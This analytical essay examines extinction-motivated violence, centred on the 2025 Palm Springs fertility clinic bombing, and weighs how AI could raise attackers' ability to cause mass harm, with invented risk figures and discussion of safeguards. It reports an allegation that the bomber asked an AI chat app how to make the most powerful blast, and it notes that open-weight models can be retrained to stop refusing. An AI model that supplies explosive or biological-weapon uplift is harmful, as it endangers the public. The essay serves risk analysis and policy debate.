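Bartkus said in a 30-minute recording that his aim was "to get people's attention", and he did not expect a car bomb to sterilise the planet. He complained that social media companies were censoring efilists, set up a website with answers to likely questions, and tried to livestream his death. He picked a fertility clinic as a symbol of procreation. The clinic was closed, which may mean that he cared more about attacking the building than about killing anyone inside, but the bomb shattered the windows of nearby buildings and could easily have killed passers-by.

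Federal authorities soon charged a second man, Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, Washington. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, reported allegations that Park had met Bartkus on antinatalist forums, shipped him chemicals, and spent about two weeks at Bartkus's family home early in 2025, experimenting with him in the garage. Park flew to Poland four days after the bombing, and Polish authorities sent him back. He died in federal custody in Los Angeles on 24 June 2025, so the case never went to trial.

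The complaint also alleged that Bartkus consulted an AI chat application about explosives three days before Park's visit, and that the conversation centred on how to produce the most powerful blast. The published allegations don't establish how much the chatbot helped him and how much Park did. According to the complaint, Park had been buying materials since 2022 and kept handwritten notes on explosives.

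### Belief and violence

The FBI said that Bartkus acted out of antinatalism, according to The Washington Times (2025). Baumgartner argues that a philosophical critique of procreation has "congealed into a moral justification for extinction" in some online communities. There is decent evidence for a connection between the belief and the attack. Pozzoli found that several prominent efilists had justified or played down violence, and a few had openly advocated it. The belief also explains why Bartkus chose a fertility clinic, since somebody who was merely angry would have had no particular reason to target one. He also seems to have found an accomplice through the forums.

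Park's history fits this reading best. He had posted on an antinatalist forum for nearly a decade, talked in 2016 of recruiting others, and, according to relatives, had made pro-mortalist statements since high school. In March 2025, two months after he had allegedly sent Bartkus the first chemicals, he was looking for people to join protests in Washington state. This timing suggests that he didn't turn to violence after peaceful methods failed. He may have wanted both protest and violence, or he may have used the protests to find more accomplices.

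Bartkus's life gives more support to the opposite view, that a violent or desperate person found a belief to suit him. His father said Bartkus burned down the family home at age nine. Bartkus wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, and said in the recording that he was "angry that I exist". The fire and the disorder suggest that his troubles began before he was likely to have read any efilist material. But a childhood fire is weak evidence about a bombing sixteen years later, and very few people with that diagnosis attack anyone.

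Bartkus directed readers to transcripts of videos attributed to the man who murdered 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. The speaker in those videos said that he differed from the efilists in several ways but supported them because he hated "life and value". Efilists are supposed to want to end suffering, so it is strange for one to recommend someone who had inflicted so much of it. Pozzoli also found that Bartkus copied the question-and-answer format used by the Christchurch mosque attacker, though their ideologies had little in common. If attackers with incompatible beliefs imitate one another this closely, the wish to carry out an attack may matter more than the belief that justifies it.

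Baumgartner places the bombing in the FBI's category of "nihilistic violent extremism", along with school shooters who mixed racial hatred with admiration for earlier killers. But he also reports that efilism is not nihilistic, because its followers believe they have a moral duty to end suffering. Either Bartkus acted out of that duty and does not belong in the category, or the duty was incidental and efilism explains little about the bombing.

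The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* attributes the attack to despair over political choices, but millions of people share that despair and do nothing violent. The peaceful record of the older groups is better evidence, though weaker than it looks. Nobody has reported an attack by a VHEMT volunteer in 35 years. But even if none of the roughly 400 people on its 1995 mailing list ever attacked anyone, the true rate could be as high as 3/400, or about 0.75%, by a standard rule of thumb. The rate in the general population is far lower, so the belief could multiply the risk many times without producing a case in a group this small.

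My best guess is that believing humanity should end rarely makes someone want to kill, but it can give someone who already wants to kill a target, a sense of duty, and sometimes a partner.

 

Users of antinatalist forums had warned months before the bombing that some members were becoming more radical, as Baxter reported in *Was ‘efilism’ the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?* (2025). The day after the attack, the YouTuber inmendham, whose videos Bartkus had recommended, denounced it and described lonely people with little investment in their own existence as dangerous. He had an obvious interest in blaming Bartkus rather than the philosophy. Still, people who hold these views peacefully may be the first to hear from someone who doesn't, and they are less likely to report that person if the police treat all of them as suspects.

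## Whether such people could succeed, and what AI changes

Nobody described so far came close to ending humanity, and most never tried. The chance that somebody will succeed depends on four factors: how many people want everyone dead, what share of them would act on the wish, what share of those could get the means in a given year, and how likely a single attempt is to kill everyone. Multiplying them gives the expected number of successes per year. When that number is very small, it nearly equals the yearly probability of extinction.

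Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100 million wants extinction and would act on it. That is 80 people in a world of eight billion. Suppose 1% of them are able to try in a given year, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. The yearly risk is then 80 × 0.01 × 0.00001, or 8 in a million. The table shows what the risk would be if AI changed one or two of these numbers.

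| Invented case | Attempts per year | Risk per year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% can try, 1 in 100,000 succeeds | 0.8 | 8 in a million | 0.08% |
| AI raises the 1% to 10% | 8 | 80 in a million | 0.8% |
| AI also makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed | 8 | 800 in a million | 7.7% |

The example is more useful for showing how the risk would change than for estimating its size. If each of the three starting numbers could be ten times too high or too low, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 8 in a billion to 8 in a thousand. Humanity would probably die out within a century at the top of that range, while almost any other danger would deserve more attention at the bottom.

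### How much is known about each factor

Only the first factor has survey data, and the surveys measure something broader than a wish for everyone to die. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 6.5% and 6.8% said it would be good, as did 9.1% of a Chinese sample of 143 people.

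That comes to about 42 people out of 579. The same share of the world's population would be more than 500 million people, millions of times the 80 in the example. The samples were small and came from online panels, where a few careless clicks can inflate a rare answer. More importantly, the question was about an outcome, so a peaceful VHEMT volunteer could honestly answer "good". Most participants pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, but it isn't clear whether the minority who welcomed extinction did too.

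Nobody has measured the second factor, the share who would act. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would press a button and sacrifice himself if it meant millions of people would die. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote him as an example of extreme environmentalism, but saying this didn't require him to act, and millions of deaths would leave most of humanity alive. They also discuss RISE, a group in 1970s Chicago that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Unlike Linkola, RISE had a plan, but its members meant to survive, so the species would have continued even if they had succeeded.

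The evidence on the third factor comes from the few groups known to have sought terrible weapons. There is no direct evidence on the fourth, because a successful attempt would leave nobody to study it. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that past failures may be a misleading guide, since a successful attempt might look quite different.

### Few people and a very hard task

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or the collapse of civilization in the near to medium term, although it is possible in theory. They argue that a direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with state backing. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* also describes the motive as "by no means common among terrorists".

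The deadliest terrorist attack so far, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people. Killing everyone would require more than two million times as many deaths, and the last survivors would probably be the hardest to reach. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could conceivably make for this purpose, because a disease can spread without further help. Even so, natural barriers and the public health response make it hard for any disease to kill the whole species, and experts disagree about whether biotechnology will overcome those obstacles. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but its biological weapons caused no known deaths.

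Some published estimates of the danger are nonetheless high. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, compared with 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Exaggerating the risks*, argues that Ord does not give enough support for the higher figure. He also argues that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their estimates, which are often orders of magnitude lower. Ord's figure could be correct even if Thorstad is right, but it would be a mistake to use it in a calculation as though it were a measurement. It also covers engineered pandemics in general, so it is of little use for estimating the risk from terrorists in particular.

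Forecasters disagree about how likely engineered pathogens are to cause human extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a forecasting tournament held in 2022, before today's AI models existed. The median estimate was 0.01% among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and 1% among experts on biological risk. Although the experts thought extinction was a hundred times as likely, they expected fewer biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did. These answers don't contradict each other, since an accident could also cause extinction, but they suggest that the forecasters did not base their percentages on a detailed picture of how a catastrophe would happen.

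### One success would be enough

People who worry about this risk think that causing human extinction could become easier. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers the possibility that at some level of technology, civilization would almost certainly be devastated unless society changed in important ways. One of his examples is home biology tools that let anybody with basic training kill millions of people. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so would harm them greatly. This group also includes people who don't want everyone dead, such as Ted Kaczynski.

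If such a tool existed, it would not matter much that extremists tend to be disorganised and unskilled, because using it would take little organisation or skill. Stopping most of them would not be enough. Kallenborn and Ackerman recall the Irish Republican Army's taunt that its targets had to be lucky every time, while the attackers needed to be lucky only once.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, doubts the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison or germs. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. This is a good objection to the claim that the trend is already visible. It is weaker against Bostrom, who does not claim that our world is in fact vulnerable. A single discovery could change the situation without any gradual trend beforehand. Still, a weapon that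 killed millions would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so even Bostrom's example falls far short of extinction.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe an easier route, which is to sabotage the defence against a different danger. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, a saboteur could cause extinction without attacking anyone, by delaying the mission to deflect it. This might take only modest skill, but it would matter only if the asteroid were already on its way. Most of the possibilities they consider either require great skill or depend on rare circumstances like these.

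### Fewer steps, or only easier ones

AI could alter this trade-off by supplying some of the skill. The effect depends on which parts of the task it helps with, as a simple model of biological risk shows. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Weak actors are far more numerous than powerful ones but are more likely to fail at each step. Their chances of failure compound over a long chain, so the most likely culprit is a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

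Suppose a well-funded programme has a 90% chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 10% chance, and there are a million equally willing amateurs for every such programme. With seven steps, the programme is about five times as likely to be the source as all the amateurs together. With six steps, the amateurs are about twice as likely as the programme, and with three, more than a thousand times as likely. These numbers are also invented, but they show why removing even a few steps could matter more than it first appears.

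Sandberg and Nelson also found that, if the steps are not equally difficult, the hardest one mainly limits an actor. Suppose an amateur has an even chance at each of four steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance at a fifth. Perfect advice on the first four would raise the overall chance from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,000, but raising it further would require help with the fifth. A chatbot may not help much with that step if people learn it only through years of practice. Kallenborn and Ackerman similarly consider future technologies much less risky if using them takes this kind of experience. However, in 2023 they named AI as an advance that might lower the barriers considerably.

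Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about AI helping both novices and experts. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says there may be many people who would kill millions if they had an easy way to do it, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". He says AI may also let people who already have expertise cause more destruction. In terms of the four factors, help for novices raises the number of attempts, while help for experts raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Help for experts may matter more for extinction, since a novice who completes a crude attack is still very unlikely to kill everyone.

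Transformer judges that warnings like Amodei's rest on limited evidence and have theoretical problems, and notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet. That is only mildly reassuring, because so few people would want to carry out such an attack that several years without one would be likely even if AI had made it much easier. The Palm Springs bomber allegedly consulted a chatbot about explosives, which suggests that violent people will turn to AI for help, but he used an ordinary car bomb.

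A controlled trial is a better way to measure uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from AI. Researchers give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do at harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Testing the model's knowledge is easier but doesn't directly measure uplift, since a novice may be unable to carry out instructions that an expert would find clear. Even a good trial leaves out much of what an attacker would face, such as the need for secrecy and months of sustained work. A clear result would help in assessing the third factor, access to the means. It would provide little evidence about the fourth, because completing a laboratory task is far easier than killing everyone.

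### Refusals, restricted release and open weights

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts, or give its most capable version only to customers it has checked. In the invented example, AI raised the share of would-be attackers who could try from 1% to 10%. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten of the people AI would otherwise have enabled, the share would be 1.9% and the yearly risk would be about 15 in a million instead of 80.

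Open-weight models limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Their developers publish the numerical values that make the model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot monitor those copies or take them back, and users can retrain them to stop refusing requests. Safeguards on a closed model therefore prevent misuse of a particular ability only until an open model has it. The delay can still be worthwhile if governments and laboratories use it to improve their defences.

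Other steps towards a biological release can still be controlled, whatever happens to AI. Sandberg and Nelson recommend making sure that the steps are difficult enough and cannot easily be bypassed. If advice becomes easy to get, restricting access to dangerous materials becomes more important.

Controls also have drawbacks. A model that refuses questions about disease will frustrate doctors and vaccine researchers. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine terrorists contributing to a catastrophe they never intended. In their scenario, governments respond to a limited biological attack by restricting research so severely that scientists cannot cope with a later natural pandemic.

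### People who already have the means

Most of this difficulty disappears for a government or a large company, and Luke Kemp's "agents of doom" are organisations of this kind. *Agents of Doom*, a notice from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". In Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, which he says compete for profit and power while covering up the risks.

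These groups do not want extinction, so the calculation for the 80 people does not apply to them. They could cause it through an accident or a gamble they are willing to take, which makes them more like Torres's 500 people who might press a button by mistake. Some leaders of AI companies have described the danger themselves. Torres quotes Sam Altman writing in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Someone can believe that and still build it, perhaps because they expect a less careful rival to build it otherwise.

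Kemp is more convincing about who holds dangerous technology than about who is to blame. Billions of people burn the fuel that oil companies sell, and powerful institutions also run the laboratories and health services that would have to stop a pandemic. But those on his list are far more likely to be able to cause a global catastrophe today than extinctionists are.

A malevolent leader would combine harmful intentions with the power of a state. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, look at rulers such as Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who showed strong signs of narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. They argue that such a person in charge of an advanced AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs, and might use the technology to make their rule permanent. They admit that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to these wider risks is "fairly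 weak". Historians may also look harder for cruelty in a ruler who caused a disaster than in one who did not. The danger is mostly what Torres calls stagnation, since a dictator needs people to rule over.

Another group would be content for machines or enhanced "posthumans" to take humanity's place. Torres argues that whether these people favour extinction depends on what "humanity" means. Replacement by digital beings would end humanity if the word means only our own species, but not if it also includes whatever descends from us. Some transhumanists and longtermists call extinction one of the worst things that could happen, yet their hopes for the future would count as pro-extinctionist under the narrower definition.

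People who want machines to inherit the Earth are closer to VHEMT than they might like, though Knight would leave the planet to wildlife and insists that everyone must consent. Anyone who holds the machine version of the view and works at a leading AI company is also much closer to having the means to end humanity than Knight or the Gaia Liberation Front ever was. Torres is sceptical that superintelligence will kill everyone, so the point is more about what these people hope for than what they are likely to achieve.

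### The cost of suspecting believers

Watching everyone who says that humanity should end would be a poor way for governments to find dangerous people, because most people who favour extinction reject violence. Even a very accurate test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose it identified 99% of the 80 people in the example and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of everybody else. It would catch about 79 of the 80, along with eight million innocent people.

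Kallenborn and Ackerman propose that intelligence or police agencies keep track of groups with existential motives, including some that hold active apocalyptic beliefs but have never engaged in terrorism. They acknowledge that tracking these non-violent groups raises difficult questions about freedom of religion and speech. They also ask what a government might feel entitled to do if it believed humanity's survival was at stake, given that the United States justified torture as preventing another 11 September. A government might also use the threat as a pretext for repression without believing in it. In their view, a long cycle of attacks and repression could destabilise society enough to make other existential risks worse.

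Surveillance of this kind would also tend to find people who are open about their views, such as Knight, who has given interviews for 35 years. Althaus and Baumann observe that the most dangerous malevolent people have strong reasons to hide what they are like. People's actions are a more useful signal than their opinions. For example, the explosive materials that Daniel Park allegedly bought before the Palm Springs bombing were a much better reason to investigate him than views he shared with many people who never hurt anyone.
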